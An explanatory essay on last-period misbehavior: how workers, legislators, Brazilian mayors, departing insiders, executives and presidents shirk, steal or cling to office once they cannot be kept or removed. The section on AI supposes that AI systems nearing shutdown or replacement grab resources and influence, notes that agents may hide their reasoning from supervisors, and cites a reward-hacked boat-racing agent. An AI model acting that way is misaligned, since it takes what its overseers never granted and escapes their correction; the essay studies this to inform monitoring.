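# Effort costs and goal pursuit as motives for last-period misbehavior by humans and AI

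## What is last-period misbehavior, and what motives can lie behind it?

Last-period misbehavior is bad conduct by someone who is about to leave a position and so no longer has to worry about keeping it. The last period is the final stretch of a job, term, game or deployment, after which nobody can reward or punish the person by keeping or removing them. Economists and political scientists look for this misbehavior in workers close to leaving a firm and in politicians who can't run again. People now ask whether AI systems do it too, since they also reach the end of a task and a developer can shut them down or replace them.

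A mayor in her final term, who cannot legally run again, may skip committee meetings, steer a road contract to a friend's company, or force through a tram line that she has wanted for years and that most of her voters oppose. In her first term, any of these could have lost her the next election.

An agent's reasons for misbehaving in the last period may differ a lot from case to case, and one argument about AI depends on that difference. Very roughly, the argument is that people slack off at the end because work is tiring, but machines don't tire, so developers only need to watch for machines trying to take things for themselves. To judge this argument, we need to know what keeps agents in line before the end and what they want once those restraints stop working.

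### Principal, agent and hidden action

Economists call the mayor's voters the *principal*, the party who delegates work. The mayor is the *agent*, who does the work and knows more than the principal about how she did it. Geys and Mause (2016) use these terms in *The Limits of Electoral Control* to describe how elections are supposed to keep members of the British parliament working for their voters.

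Last-period misbehavior requires that the agent want something the principal doesn't, and that the principal can't easily see what the agent is doing. Bronars (1997) points out that if voters have picked politicians who already share their views, those politicians should keep voting the same way once they no longer face reelection. Poor monitoring therefore isn't enough to create a last-period problem if the agent and principal have the same aims.

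The monitoring half of the problem is called *hidden action*, or moral hazard. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates it with a gold mine. A worker who digs hard finds $2,000 of gold with probability two thirds and $500 otherwise. If he slacks, those odds are reversed. Digging hard lowers his satisfaction by 10 units, and his employer sees only the gold. On a fixed wage he gains nothing by digging hard, so he slacks. The employer foresees this, pays as little as possible, and expects $1,000 of gold, where hard digging would have brought in an average of $1,500.

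A bonus for a good find could get the worker to dig hard, but it can cost the employer more than the slacking does. Rauba and colleagues put the necessary bonus at $100, which looks like a mistake. In their set-up, the worker's satisfaction from money is the square root of the dollar amount, so $100 gives him 10 units. Digging hard only raises his chance of getting the bonus from one third to two thirds, an expected gain of about 3 units, while the effort takes away 10. The bonus would have to be $900. An employer who paid it would expect a profit of $900, which is less than he makes by letting the worker slack.

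### Why the prospect of staying keeps people in line

An employer who expects to deal with the same worker next year can also threaten to fire him. The standard reference is *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), which is about officials who might take bribes. As Rasmusen (1992) summarizes this line of work, the employer pays a high wage so that the loss from being fired deters misbehavior. Edegan's study notes (2016) on Becker and Stigler's paper present the model as a two-period game in which a government sets a wage for each period and an official weighs the benefit of a bribe against the probability of getting caught. High wages are expensive, but according to the notes, the government can recoup the money by charging officials a fee to enter the job.

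An agent stays honest as long as the chance of getting caught, multiplied by what he would lose if dismissed, is at least as large as what he gains by misbehaving. That potential loss is his *continuation value*, which is how much more he expects to gain by keeping the position than by taking his next best option. If a bribe is worth $10,000 and the chance of detection is one in ten, the job has to be worth at least $100,000 more to him than that alternative to keep him honest.

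Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, apply the same reasoning to effort. Their workers like wages and dislike working, so that a worker's satisfaction is his wage *w* minus his effort *e*. The employer catches shirkers at a rate *q* and fires them. Write V_E for the value of having the job and V_U for the value of being unemployed. A worker then puts in the effort only if

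q × (V_E − V_U) ≥ e.

If a fired worker can immediately get an equally good job, V_E equals V_U, so the left side is zero and everybody shirks. Shapiro and Stiglitz conclude that some unemployment must exist for the threat of dismissal to deter shirking.

Solving for the wage gives a version in which the approach of the end becomes visible:

w ≥ r × V_U + (r + b + q) × e / q.

Here *r* is the rate at which the worker discounts the future, and *b* is the rate at which people leave the job for reasons unrelated to their conduct, such as moving to another town. The higher *b* is, the more the employer has to pay for honest work, because someone who will have to leave anyway "might as well cheat on the firm," as Shapiro and Stiglitz put it. As an invented example, suppose effort is worth 10, the discount rate is 0.05 a year and the detection rate is 0.5 a year. The employer must then pay 13 above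 the baseline r × V_U if workers stay ten years on average (*b* = 0.1), and 51 above it if they stay six months (*b* = 2).

Rasmusen thinks high pay may work in another way, by making workers want extra money less and so reducing their temptation to steal. If so, good pay should deter theft on the last day as well as the first, since the effect doesn't depend on having a job to lose.

### Why the discipline fails in the last period, and may fail earlier

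In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, workers live forever and leave their jobs at random times, so a job always has some expected future. When a job has a fixed end date, the employer has no future employment to take away on the final day, and the agent loses nothing by being dismissed. Any temptation to slack or steal, however small, is then larger than the expected penalty.

In theory, last-period misbehavior spreads to earlier periods. Suppose a client hires a contractor for ten monthly jobs, and both know there will be no eleventh. Each month the client can offer generous or minimal terms, and the contractor can work carefully or cut corners. In month ten the contractor will cut corners, because careful work can no longer lead to better terms later. The client knows that, so she will offer minimal terms in month ten whatever happened in month nine. Careful work in month nine therefore won't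 lead to better terms either, so the contractor cuts corners then too. The same reasoning applies to month eight, and so on back to the first month. Solving a game this way, from its last move back to its first, is called *backward induction*.

The argument has many steps, and it fails if any one of them fails. It requires both sides to know exactly when the relationship ends, to reason this way, and to expect the other to do the same. Most real jobs don't meet those conditions. The argument also requires that nothing be at stake outside the ten jobs, and often something is.

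A pension is the plainest example. A police officer who could forfeit his pension for misconduct has a great deal to lose even on his last day. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies this kind of wage theory to that case. Reputation can have a similar effect. Copeland's *Last term problem* links the good conduct of some departing Oklahoma legislators to the prestigious posts they went on to. An employer could also require a worker to deposit a bond, which the employer keeps if the worker shirks. Shapiro and Stiglitz are doubtful about bonds because workers may not have the money and because the employer gains by accusing an honest worker and keeping the deposit. They have the same doubt about wages that rise with seniority, which amount to a bond that the employer returns later in the worker's career.

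So "last period" describes a person's incentives more than the calendar. A retiring officer who could forfeit his pension still has a reason to behave well on his last day. If nobody will ever check on a worker, the threat of punishment may not restrain him even in his first week.

### Three motives

In the models, an agent who is free to misbehave does so only if she wants something that her principal doesn't want. There are at least three possible motives.

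She may want to save effort. *Effort cost* is the comfort, energy and leisure that the agent loses by working harder. *Shirking* is doing less or worse work than she agreed to, in order to avoid that cost. She may instead want *private consumption*, meaning benefits she enjoys personally, such as money and perks. Free time also counts, so the boundary with saving effort is blurred. An afternoon of golf, for example, is both a rest from work and a treat. Or her motive may be *goal pursuit*, meaning that she cares about an outcome in the world apart from her own ease or income, as the mayor cares about her tram line.

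*Taking* is a separate idea because it describes an action, whatever the agent's motive. It means acquiring money, assets, access or influence that the principal did not grant. People take for private consumption or to get the means for some goal.

The difficulty for anyone who studies this is that nearly every act at the end of a job can serve nearly every motive. The mayor's three misdeeds looked at first as if each had its natural explanation. They don't:

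| What the mayor does | To save effort | For private consumption | For a goal in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips committee meetings | The papers are long and dull | She spends the afternoons on paid consulting | Her absence denies a quorum to a plan she thinks harmful |
| Gives the road contract to a friend | A proper tender would take months of work | The friend will put her on his board next year | She trusts only his firm to build the cycle lanes she believes in |
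| Forces through the tram line | Consulting the residents is tiresome | She owns land near the terminus | She is convinced that the city needs it |

Missed meetings matter most here because researchers can count them. Geys and Mause note that scholars have traditionally understood shirking in a final term as swapping work for leisure. They object that members of parliament have limited time and may spend the hours they withdraw from parliament on outside interests, such as preparing for their next career. They therefore use "shirking" for any cut in parliamentary effort on behalf of voters, whether the member wants leisure or something else, so the term no longer identifies a motive. They also separate members who retire, change careers or lose their seats, because each group should be expected to behave differently. This separation is a sensible way to study motives indirectly.

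*Out of Office, Out of Step?*, a paper on outgoing members of the US House, uses the word "shirking" even more broadly, applying "ideological shirking" to a shift toward more extreme votes. A congressman who votes his conscience before leaving is pursuing a goal rather than resting, and this may take him more effort than following his party's line.

Goal pursuit can sometimes benefit the principal. In *Unraveling Short and Farsightedness in Politics*, Gersbach and Ponta observe that without the threat of deselection, some politicians may work less, while others may adopt policies that are unpopular now but beneficial later. A principal who mistook one motive for the other could easily choose the wrong remedy. Gersbach and Ponta propose letting politicians choose between a fixed pension and one that rises with their party's vote share at the next election, which is meant to restore effort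 without discouraging long-term policies.

### The argument about AI systems

The principal-agent framework applies fairly naturally to AI. Rauba and colleagues list several reasons why a supervisor can't fully see what an AI agent does. The supervisor may never have seen the text in the agent's *context window*, which is the text a language model can take into account at once. The agent's parameters are hard to interpret, and it may reveal its reasoning selectively or not at all.

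The other ingredient, divergent aims, comes from a different place. People bring their own wants to a job, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, remark, whereas an AI system in principle gets its goal from its designer. Conflict arises because the designer's stated reward fails to match what he really wanted, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such mismatches as routine and largely unavoidable. A designer who writes down a reward has no obvious reason to write fatigue into it. That is the intuition behind the argument, which in full runs like this:

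1. Much of the misconduct of people at the end of a job is shirking.
2. People shirk because effort costs them something.
3. AI systems bear no effort cost.
4. So AI systems will not shirk in the last period, and the misbehavior that remains is taking.
5. So whoever monitors AI systems near the end of a deployment should shift attention from poor work to grabs for resources and influence.

The claims that much human misconduct is shirking (premise 1) and that AI systems bear no effort cost (premise 3) are empirical. Whether the claim that people shirk because of effort cost (premise 2) is also empirical depends on what "shirking" means. If it means working less in order to save effort, premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 1 then needs evidence about motives, and the usual evidence is about acts. For example, LegBranch's *How do electoral incentives affect legislator behavior?* reports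 that US state legislators miss roll-call votes more often in a final term. If "shirking" means any drop in work, as it does for Geys and Mause, premise 1 is much easier to support, but premise 2 becomes an empirical claim that is false at least some of the time. The argument needs one meaning throughout, but it is easy to read premise 1 with the loose meaning and premise 2 with the strict one.

The step to taking (premise 4) is an inference with a gap. Removing effort cost removes one reason for bad work, but an agent that never tires might still do a job badly because success would harm a goal of its own. Even simple systems can leave work undone without resting or taking anything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a reinforcement learning system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing video game. It learned to score well by circling around the targets, and it never finished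 the race. An observer who had only the finishing times might have mistaken that for slacking.

The advice about monitoring (premise 5) is a practical judgment that wouldn't follow even if the earlier premises were all true, because where to look also depends on how much damage each kind of misbehavior does and how easily a monitor can spot it. Those are empirical questions too. A monitor who stops checking for poor work because machines don't get tired will miss work that is poor for other reasons.

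## How much human misconduct at the end of a job is about saving effort?

Nobody has directly measured how much misconduct at the end of a job is about saving effort. There is good evidence that some people work less once they can't keep their position, but very little about what they do with the extra time. Researchers also tend to study one kind of misconduct at a time. Some count missed votes, others count corruption by mayors in their final term, and there is no common scale for combining them. So the premise that much of this misconduct is shirking rests mainly on studies showing that work declines.

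The best of these studies concern American state legislators. In states with term limits, the law decides when a legislator has to leave, so researchers needn't worry as much that people quit because they had already lost interest. *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, a 2022 study by Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall, found that these legislators miss more roll-call votes in a final term. The study uses data on about 780,000 bills and more than 16 million roll-call voting records, covering roughly 6,000 legislators. Its main sample has 14 states, all with limits of three terms or more.

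### Comparing legislators with themselves

A simple comparison of legislators in their final term with newer colleagues can give the wrong answer, because anyone who reaches a final term has won several elections and is probably better at the job than the average newcomer.

Fouirnaies and Hall use a simple model to show how misleading it can be to compare final-term politicians with newcomers. In the model, competent politicians always get good results if they work hard and sometimes do if they slack, while incompetent ones never do. Suppose that half of all newcomers are competent and that a competent politician who slacks succeeds 70% of the time (both numbers are invented). The competent newcomers work hard in their first term, so 50% of newcomers get good results. Voters reelect exactly those people, who then slack in their final term and succeed 70% of the time. Final-term politicians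 therefore get good results more often than newcomers, even though all of them work less hard than they did in their first term.

Fouirnaies and Hall avoid this by comparing each legislator with herself. Their method, *difference-in-differences*, takes the change in a legislator's work between her earlier terms and her last one. It then subtracts the change over the same period among colleagues in the same chamber who can still run again. If her attendance drops from 92% to 88% while theirs drops from 91% to 90%, the estimated effect of losing the chance of reelection is a drop of 3 percentage points. As an equation, it is

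productivity = β × (final term) + α + δ + ε,

where α is a constant for each legislator, δ is a constant for each chamber in each term, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. The constant α absorbs lasting differences in talent or diligence between legislators, and δ absorbs anything that affects a whole chamber at once, such as a budget crisis. The effect of interest is β.

The method assumes that without the term limit, the legislator's work would have changed as her colleagues' did. That may be wrong, because these colleagues all have less experience than she does. If newcomers improve quickly while veterans have nothing left to learn, a veteran whose work hasn't changed will seem to be slacking. Fouirnaies and Hall therefore tried several other comparison groups, including equally experienced legislators in New York and Texas, which have no term limits.

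### How large the drop is

In their preferred version, Fouirnaies and Hall found a drop in all three kinds of work that they measured:

| Measure | Average | Change in the final term | Proportional change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll-call votes missed | about 10% | up 2.7 percentage points | up 27% |
| Bills sponsored | 27 | down 1.6 | down 6% |
| Committee activity | 3.8 | down 0.3 | down 8% |

The committee score gives a legislator one point for each committee she sits on, two if she is its vice chair, and three if she chairs it. When Fouirnaies and Hall combined the three measures into one index, the final-term drop was 0.24 standard deviations. With other comparison groups, the drop ranged from 0.09 to 0.41. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, but its size depends a lot on the comparison group.

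These numbers are rather small for an argument that treats shirking as the main thing people do at the end of a job. In the model, a politician who can't be reelected stops making an effort, but real legislators in their final term still vote on about 88% of roll calls. Fouirnaies and Hall think they have probably underestimated the effect, since some of these legislators plan to run for another office and still have voters to please. But even if the true drop in attendance were twice as large, final-term legislators would still vote on about 85% of roll calls, so most of their work evidently doesn't depend on the next election to their current seat.

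The drop is larger where legislators lose more from the term limit. The index falls by 0.32 standard deviations where the limit is a lifetime ban, compared with 0.19 where legislators only have to sit out a term before running again. It falls by 0.35 in the most professional legislature and by 0.15 in the least professional one. The drop also grows with legislators' pay. One would expect this pattern if the value of holding office in the future had been keeping legislators at work.

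In states where legislators may return after a break, some reach the term limit more than once. A 2018 draft of the study compares the last time a legislator reached the limit with earlier times, after which the same person ran again. The effect on bill sponsorship was more negative the last time, by roughly a quarter of a legislator's bills. The estimate is imprecise, but differences between diligent and lazy people can't easily explain it, because the draft compares the same people at different times.

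### Where the time might go

If people do less work when an incentive disappears, the incentive was motivating some of their work, but the drop in work doesn't show what they gained by doing less.

The model makes this easy to see. Let *B* be the value of staying in office, *c* the cost of working hard, and γ the chance that a competent politician gets a good result without working hard. She works hard in her first term if

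B − c > γB.

With γ at 70%, a legislator works hard as long as the cost *c* is less than 30% of what the office is worth to her. Fouirnaies and Hall call *c* the cost of effort, but the inequality also holds if *c* is lost consulting income or evenings she could have spent with a future employer. In her final term there is no reelection to win, so any positive *c* is enough to make her cut back. The model would fit the data equally well if all final-term legislators were exhausted or if they were all busy looking for jobs.

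Fouirnaies and Hall write that the legislators could be enjoying more leisure, but could also be serving constituents in ways that the data don't cover. The larger drop in professional legislatures doesn't settle whether legislators are saving effort. Because members there work full time, they have more hours to cut, but also more need to find a new job before they leave.

Party leaders may be responsible for some of the drop. They help decide who gets committee posts, and they may prefer members who need something to show voters at the next election. In the 2018 draft, legislators were 6 percentage points less likely to hold a vice chair in their final term, from an average of 19%. Someone who loses a vice chair this way does less committee work without having slacked off. But Fouirnaies and Hall found no sign that the overall drop varied with the power of the chamber's Speaker, and missed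 votes are mostly under a legislator's own control. Legislators can also miss votes strategically, to avoid taking a position.

So saving effort could account for nearly all of the drop or very little of it. To find out, researchers would need records of how departing legislators spend their time, such as diaries or reports of outside earnings, as well as records of what they stopped doing.

### Do departing members of Congress follow their own convictions?

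Checking whether legislators also change how they vote can help narrow down the motive. A legislator who had been holding back her real views to please voters should stop doing so in her final term. If her votes don't change, goal pursuit looks less likely and leisure more likely.

John Lott made a similar argument about the US Congress. In *Legislator voting and shirking*, Bender and Lott (1996) review his study, which used ratings from six ideological groups to compare retiring and continuing members across two Congresses in the 1970s. In 199 of 216 regressions, he found no significant sign that members changed how they voted when they retired, but retiring members did vote about 11 percent less often. Bender and Lott explain the consistent positions much as Bronars does, by the views that politicians share with their voters, and the missed votes by the value politicians also place on leisure.

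This explanation is sensible, but it assumes that the retiring members used the time for leisure, which nobody observed. Members of Congress also choose when to retire, and poor health might lead a member both to miss votes and to leave.

Lott (1990), in *Attendance Rates, Political Shirking, and the Effect of Post-Elective Office Employment*, found that shirking disappeared completely only when both the retiring member and his children continued in government or lobbying jobs. Lining up this sort of job doesn't seem to require skipping votes, and it may even give a member a reason to attend. Dabros, in *Horizon problems in Congress*, similarly argues that prospective employers punish opportunism, so some retirees have a new employer to impress while they are still in office. This counts a little against job search as an explanation for absences, at least for jobs in and around government.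 Other outside work could still explain them.

Political scientists also disagree about whether departing members keep voting the same way. In 2000, Lawrence Rothenberg and Mitchell Sanders reported that departing House members shifted ideologically, contrary to earlier studies. *Shirking in the Contemporary Congress* (Carson, Crespin and colleagues, 2004) repeated the analysis with a separate baseline for each Congress, and the shift disappeared. Rothenberg and Sanders replied with a new analysis that grouped retirees with members running for statewide office. *Shirking in the Contemporary Congress Redux* (Crespin, Carson and Jenkins) separated the two groups again and found a significant shift only among those running for statewide office.

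That would suggest that members shift to appeal to new voters, not because they are free of their old ones. But the estimates are 0.028 for the office-seekers and 0.017 for the retirees, with standard errors of 0.014 and 0.012. The difference between the estimates is smaller than either standard error, so I don't think we can conclude much from only the first being significant. Tien (2001), in *Representation, Voluntary Retirement, and Shirking in the Last Term*, used ideological scores adjusted for comparison over time and reported that members who retire voluntarily do shirk.

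Members who didn't choose to leave provide a more convincing test. After a November election, the old House can keep meeting until January, so members who have just lost vote on the same bills as members who have just won. *Out of Office, Out of Step?* compares narrow losers with narrow winners from the same party in the same Congress. The losers moved toward their party's extreme by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. Their rate of missed votes also rose by 4.5 percentage points relative to the winners. Accounting for the extra absences didn't change the estimated shift, so the shift doesn't seem to come from losers turning up only for the votes they cared about most.

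These members did less work and also followed their own convictions more, which is hard to explain with a single motive. Their absences are also hard to interpret, because someone who loses her job in November and must leave by January may be busy with other things rather than resting.

State legislators, by contrast, showed almost no ideological change. Fouirnaies and Hall found that the legislators' votes became only 0.02 more extreme on a scale from 0 to 1, where the average was 0.63. Ratings by interest groups on issues such as guns and taxes mostly moved by less than 1 point out of 100. Fouirnaies and Hall point out that their method would miss shifts in opposite directions, since the average wouldn't change if one Republican moved right and another moved left by the same amount.

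*Out of Office, Out of Step?* offers another explanation, which is that voters pay much closer attention to Congress than to state legislatures. If hardly anyone knows how a state legislator votes, she can follow her convictions from the start and has no reason to change in her last term. The lack of a shift would then mean that elections hadn't been restraining her votes, not that she had no aims of her own. It gives little support to the idea that she is spending her last term on leisure.

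### Which votes do they skip?

If legislators missed votes simply because voting is tiresome, we might expect them to skip dull votes whatever their career plans. *Term limits alone do not cause legislators to shirk their duties* (Clark and Williams, 2013) examines this in state legislatures. The study separates votes on the final passage of bills from procedural votes, such as motions to end debate. Party leaders care a great deal about procedural votes because they need them to control the chamber.

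Legislators who had reached their term limit and were retiring from politics abstained about 18 percent more on procedural votes. Those who had reached the limit but were running for another office didn't abstain more. Clark and Williams think party leaders can influence the second group because its members still want a political career. Attending is equally boring for both groups, so the difference seems to come from what they stand to gain by it. The comparison doesn't show what the retirees did with their free time.

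I wouldn't put weight on the results for final-passage votes, because two accounts of the research conflict. Clark and Williams report that abstentions rose by about 16 percent among term-limited legislators seeking another office, and by about 12 percent among those who weren't. *Do Term Limits Encourage Legislators to Ignore Constituents* (The Society Pages, 2014), a summary of the same research, reports that the office-seekers voted at the same rate as before. If the 16 percent figure is right, the rise was at least as large among legislators with a campaign to run, which looks more like competing work than leisure. If the summary is right, there is no such pattern to explain.

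### A laboratory job with a known last round

An experiment can remove many of these complications. The economists Martin Brown, Armin Falk and Ernst Fehr ran one for *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (2004). Some participants played firms and offered wages. Others played workers, who accepted an offer and then chose how much effort to supply. The firm couldn't enforce any particular amount. In one version, firms could recognize workers from earlier rounds and hire them again, which gave workers a reason to build a good record. Effort in these lasting relationships was high but fell in the final round, which everyone knew was coming.

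This is good evidence that the prospect of being rehired supports effort, but poor evidence about tiredness, because "effort" in the experiment was only a number that the worker picked. Picking a lower number in the last round saved him money but no exertion. Economists would call this shirking, but in the argument about AI it is closer to private consumption. The same final-round drop could occur in any agent that cares about a cost attached to its choices, even one that cannot get tired.

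### Is effort unpleasant?

Psychology offers some support for the claim that people work less to save effort. In *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (2024), Louise David, Eliana Vassena and Erik Bijleveld pooled studies in which people rated how much mental effort a task had taken and how frustrated they had felt. Tasks that took more effort tended to be more frustrating, across many kinds of tasks and people. This makes it plausible that at least some final-term legislators skip work because they'd rather not do it. But frustration can also come from doing badly at something hard, so the link doesn't prove that people disliked the exertion itself.

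People also seek out effort. Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola collect examples in *The Effort Paradox* (2018). People climb mountains and do difficult puzzles for fun, and they often value a thing more because they worked hard to get it. Inzlicht and colleagues argue that effort can be both costly and valued, and that it is sometimes part of what makes an activity rewarding.

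Whether a legislator wants to avoid effort probably depends on the task. She may enjoy the hard work of writing a bill on an issue she cares about, and might continue it after her last election. Sitting through forty roll calls takes little mental effort but may be very boring. If she skips them to draft another bill, she will appear to be working less in the attendance records, although she may be working harder.

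## When do people take resources or push their own aims at the end?

People take things at the end of a job when the job gives them access to something valuable, they expect little punishment after they leave, and they can still use what they took. Some also use their last months to push through policies they believe in or try to avoid leaving. None of this saves effort, since rigging a contract or rewriting a constitution takes work.

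### Brazilian mayors who can't run again

The best evidence on stealing comes from Brazil. Since a constitutional amendment in 1997, Brazilian mayors have been able to serve two terms in a row, but not three. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and sending 10 to 15 auditors to each for about a week to check how the mayor had spent federal money. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used the audit reports on 476 municipalities, 270 with first-term mayors and 206 with second-term mayors. They counted money as lost to corruption if it was embezzled or spent on rigged contracts or inflated prices.

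In Itapetinga, for instance, officials posted calls for bids on school lunches one hour before the deadline, and only a firm owned by the mayor's brother bid in time. Other mayors spent education and health money on cars and apartments.

Second-term mayors lost 7.4 percent of the audited money to corruption, compared with 5.5 percent for first-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan put this gap at 27 percent. When they adjusted for differences among mayors and municipalities, the gap grew from 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points, or about $55,000 for a municipality with average federal funding.

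The gap remained when Ferraz and Finan tried to account for the possibility that second-term mayors are better at stealing because they have won more elections and had longer to learn. It was 4 points when they compared second-term mayors only with first-term mayors who went on to win reelection, and 3.8 points when they compared them with first-term mayors who had held the office before. They also compared places where the sitting mayor narrowly won in 2000 with places where he narrowly lost, since these should be similar in most other ways. Most versions of that comparison gave a gap of about 4 points, but the most flexible version gave 2.8, with too much uncertainty to rule out zero.

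Ferraz and Finan's model has an odd implication about what keeps a corrupt mayor honest in his first term. In each term he gets a chance to steal some amount *r*, which varies by luck. If he takes it in the first term, voters throw him out, so he holds back only if

r ≤ δ(μ + E),

where μ is the amount he can expect to steal in a second term, *E* is the value he puts on being mayor, and δ discounts the future. Suppose he expects to steal $100,000 next term, values the office at $50,000 and discounts by 10 percent (all invented numbers). He will then pass up any chance to steal less than $135,000, and two thirds of his reason for doing so is that he hopes to steal later. In his second term there is nothing left to protect, and he takes whatever he can. A clean first term is therefore weak evidence that a mayor is honest.

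Second-term mayors also seem to have worked less. Municipalities can get extra federal grants for roads, schools and clinics, partly depending on the mayor's efforts. In the first year of the term, first-term mayors were about 6 percentage points less likely than second-term mayors to get a grant. By the election year, the gap had shifted 14 points in favor of first-term mayors. So mayors without a next election appear to steal more and work less, although the averages don't show whether the same mayors did both.

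Ferraz and Finan found no difference between first-term and second-term mayors in careless administration, such as badly stored medicine or expired school lunches. One might expect more of it from second-term mayors if they had lost all interest in their work. But Ferraz and Finan think voters rarely notice such lapses, in which case first-term mayors had little electoral reason to prevent them either.

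### Employees who copy files on the way out

Employees who change jobs sometimes take confidential information with them. The CERT Program, a computer security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, keeps a database of insider crimes that have gone through American courts. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) reports that more than half of 48 thieves in the database stole at least some information within 30 days of their departure. Cyderes, a security company, says CERT's window covers the 30 days before and the 30 days after departure.

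Moore and colleagues also estimated that reviewing a departing employee's last 60 days would catch about 70 percent of last thefts, and that reviewing the last three weeks would catch a little over 30 percent. Only 26 cases had exact dates for both the last theft and the departure. They fitted a curve to these cases, in which each further day back from the departure accounts for about 2 percent of the remaining thefts, and used it to simulate 1,000 data sets. The estimates are rough because, as they acknowledge, the curve fitted the real dates badly. The estimates also don't show how common theft is among people who leave, because the study selected cases in which the thief left before anyone discovered the theft, and all of the cases reached a court.

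Employees who steal information around the time they leave may do so mainly because leaving gives them a use for it, and only partly because the employer can no longer fire them. An employee who plans to stay can open the company's designs at work and has little use for a private copy until he has somewhere else to use it. Caron, Shaw and Trzeciak analyzed 35 thefts in which the insider wanted information for a new job or a new business. They deliberately left out people who sold what they stole, so their cases can't show which motive is most common. Cyderes reports that, according to CERT, about a third of insiders who steal information wanted to start a business, another 40 percent were moving to a competitor, and very few stole in order to sell.

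### Chief executives and research budgets

Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, found that chief executives in industries that do a lot of research and development spent less on it in their final years in office.

Cutting a research budget saves an executive little work and may start a fight with the people who run the laboratories, so he probably isn't doing it to avoid effort. The cut does raise this year's profit, because accountants subtract research spending from profit in the year when the company spends it, while any new products arrive years later. If an executive gets a bonus of 1 percent of annual profit and cuts $20 million of research, his bonus rises by $200,000, and his successor has fewer products to sell.

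Dechow and Sloan's other results fit this explanation. The cuts were smaller when the executive owned stock in the company, since the stock price can fall immediately if investors expect fewer products later. Dechow and Sloan also found no evidence of similar cuts in investments such as buildings and machinery, where accountants spread the cost over several years. An executive who had stopped caring about the future would presumably neglect these investments as well as research, while one who wanted a higher profit this year would gain much more by cutting research.

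Other researchers have disputed whether research spending falls. Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, expected earnings-based bonuses to cause a fall, but found that spending on research and advertising tended to be largest in a chief executive's final years. A thesis by Lammertink describes a 2011 study by Cazier, who found no effect of an executive's career horizon on research spending. Cazier thinks that comparisons between different executives can mislead, partly because companies that do a lot of research may choose executives of a particular age, which would link age to research spending even if no executive changed a budget.

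Some people accept that research spending falls as executives near retirement but don't blame opportunism. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* points out that shareholders can see the research budget, so cutting it isn't really hidden action. It also cites evidence from Cheng (2004) that pay committees adjust executives' compensation near retirement to deter such cuts.

The link with pay is better supported than the link with retirement. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that companies spent less on research in years when more of the chief executive's stock and options vested, meaning that they became the executive's to keep or sell. Executives with a lot of newly vesting stock were also more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts. Stock and options can vest at any point in a career, so retirement may matter mainly because of how companies arrange pay around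 it. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short‐Termism* presents a theoretical model in which companies defer pay to encourage effort and limit manipulation. In the model, managers have more reason to inflate short-term results in their last years because more of their pay is vesting.

An executive may do worse work because his pay rewards it, without resting more or taking anything from the company. An agent that never got tired could do the same if it were rewarded for short-term results.

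### Policy in a final term, and leaders who won't leave

Politicians who no longer need votes may also do what they had wanted to do all along. Ferraz and Finan cite two studies of American governors. Besley and Case (1995) found that term limits affect fiscal policy, and List and Sturm (2006) found that they affect environmental policy too. But a change in policy doesn't prove that a governor is acting on her convictions. If spending rises in her last term, she may have always wanted a larger government, or she may have stopped bothering to argue with her agencies.

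The shift described earlier among members of Congress who had just lost an election is better evidence of goal pursuit. Their votes moved toward their party's extreme even after accounting for their extra absences, and voting yes takes no more effort than voting no. But a defeated member who hopes to work for one of the party's allies would also have a reason to vote that way.

Some leaders try to stay in office past their final term. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, collected every case since 2000 in which a president reached the end of his permitted time in office, 234 cases in 106 countries. About a third of these presidents tried to stay. Outside the strongest democracies, about half tried.

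None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. About two thirds of the attempts involved amending it. Other presidents asked the courts to reinterpret the limit, delayed elections, or introduced a new constitution and claimed that their earlier terms no longer counted. Some chose a successor they could control, as Vladimir Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev. About a third of those who tried to stay failed, usually because of popular resistance. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court that stopped an attempt.

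These presidents are trying to keep their position and its future benefits, whereas the mayor who steals in his last term profits from a position he expects to lose. Dixon and Landau argue in *Constitutional End Games* (2020) that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a term limit that forces them out only temporarily, because they can hope to return. If they are right, leaving a president something to look forward to could make him less likely to cling to office.

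### Who slackens and who takes?

The difference between a legislator who skips votes and a mayor who steals may have little to do with their characters. Besides the continuation value *V*, a thief may lose *S*, a penalty that can still hurt after the job ends, such as prison or a fine. With a gain *G* and a chance *p* of getting caught, someone who only weighs gains against losses will take if

G > p × (V + S).

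Suppose a mayor can steal $50,000 with a one in ten chance of detection. Detection would cost him an office worth $600,000 to him and $200,000 in fines. His expected loss is $80,000, so he holds back. In his final term the office no longer counts, his expected loss falls to $20,000, and he steals. (These numbers are invented too.)

Shirking easily passes this test at the end of a job. The gain may be small, but prosecutors don't charge legislators for missing a vote, so *S* is close to zero. Almost any job also offers some chance to do less, while the chance to take resources depends much more on the particular job.

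Opportunity partly explains this behavior. An ordinary legislator has one vote among many and no budget she can spend alone, while a Brazilian mayor has a lot of control over federal money. In CERT's database, scientists, engineers, programmers and salespeople, who tend to work with valuable information, are especially likely to be the ones who stole it. Presidents try to stay in office more often outside the strongest democracies, perhaps because weaker institutions make it easier, although those countries differ in many other ways.

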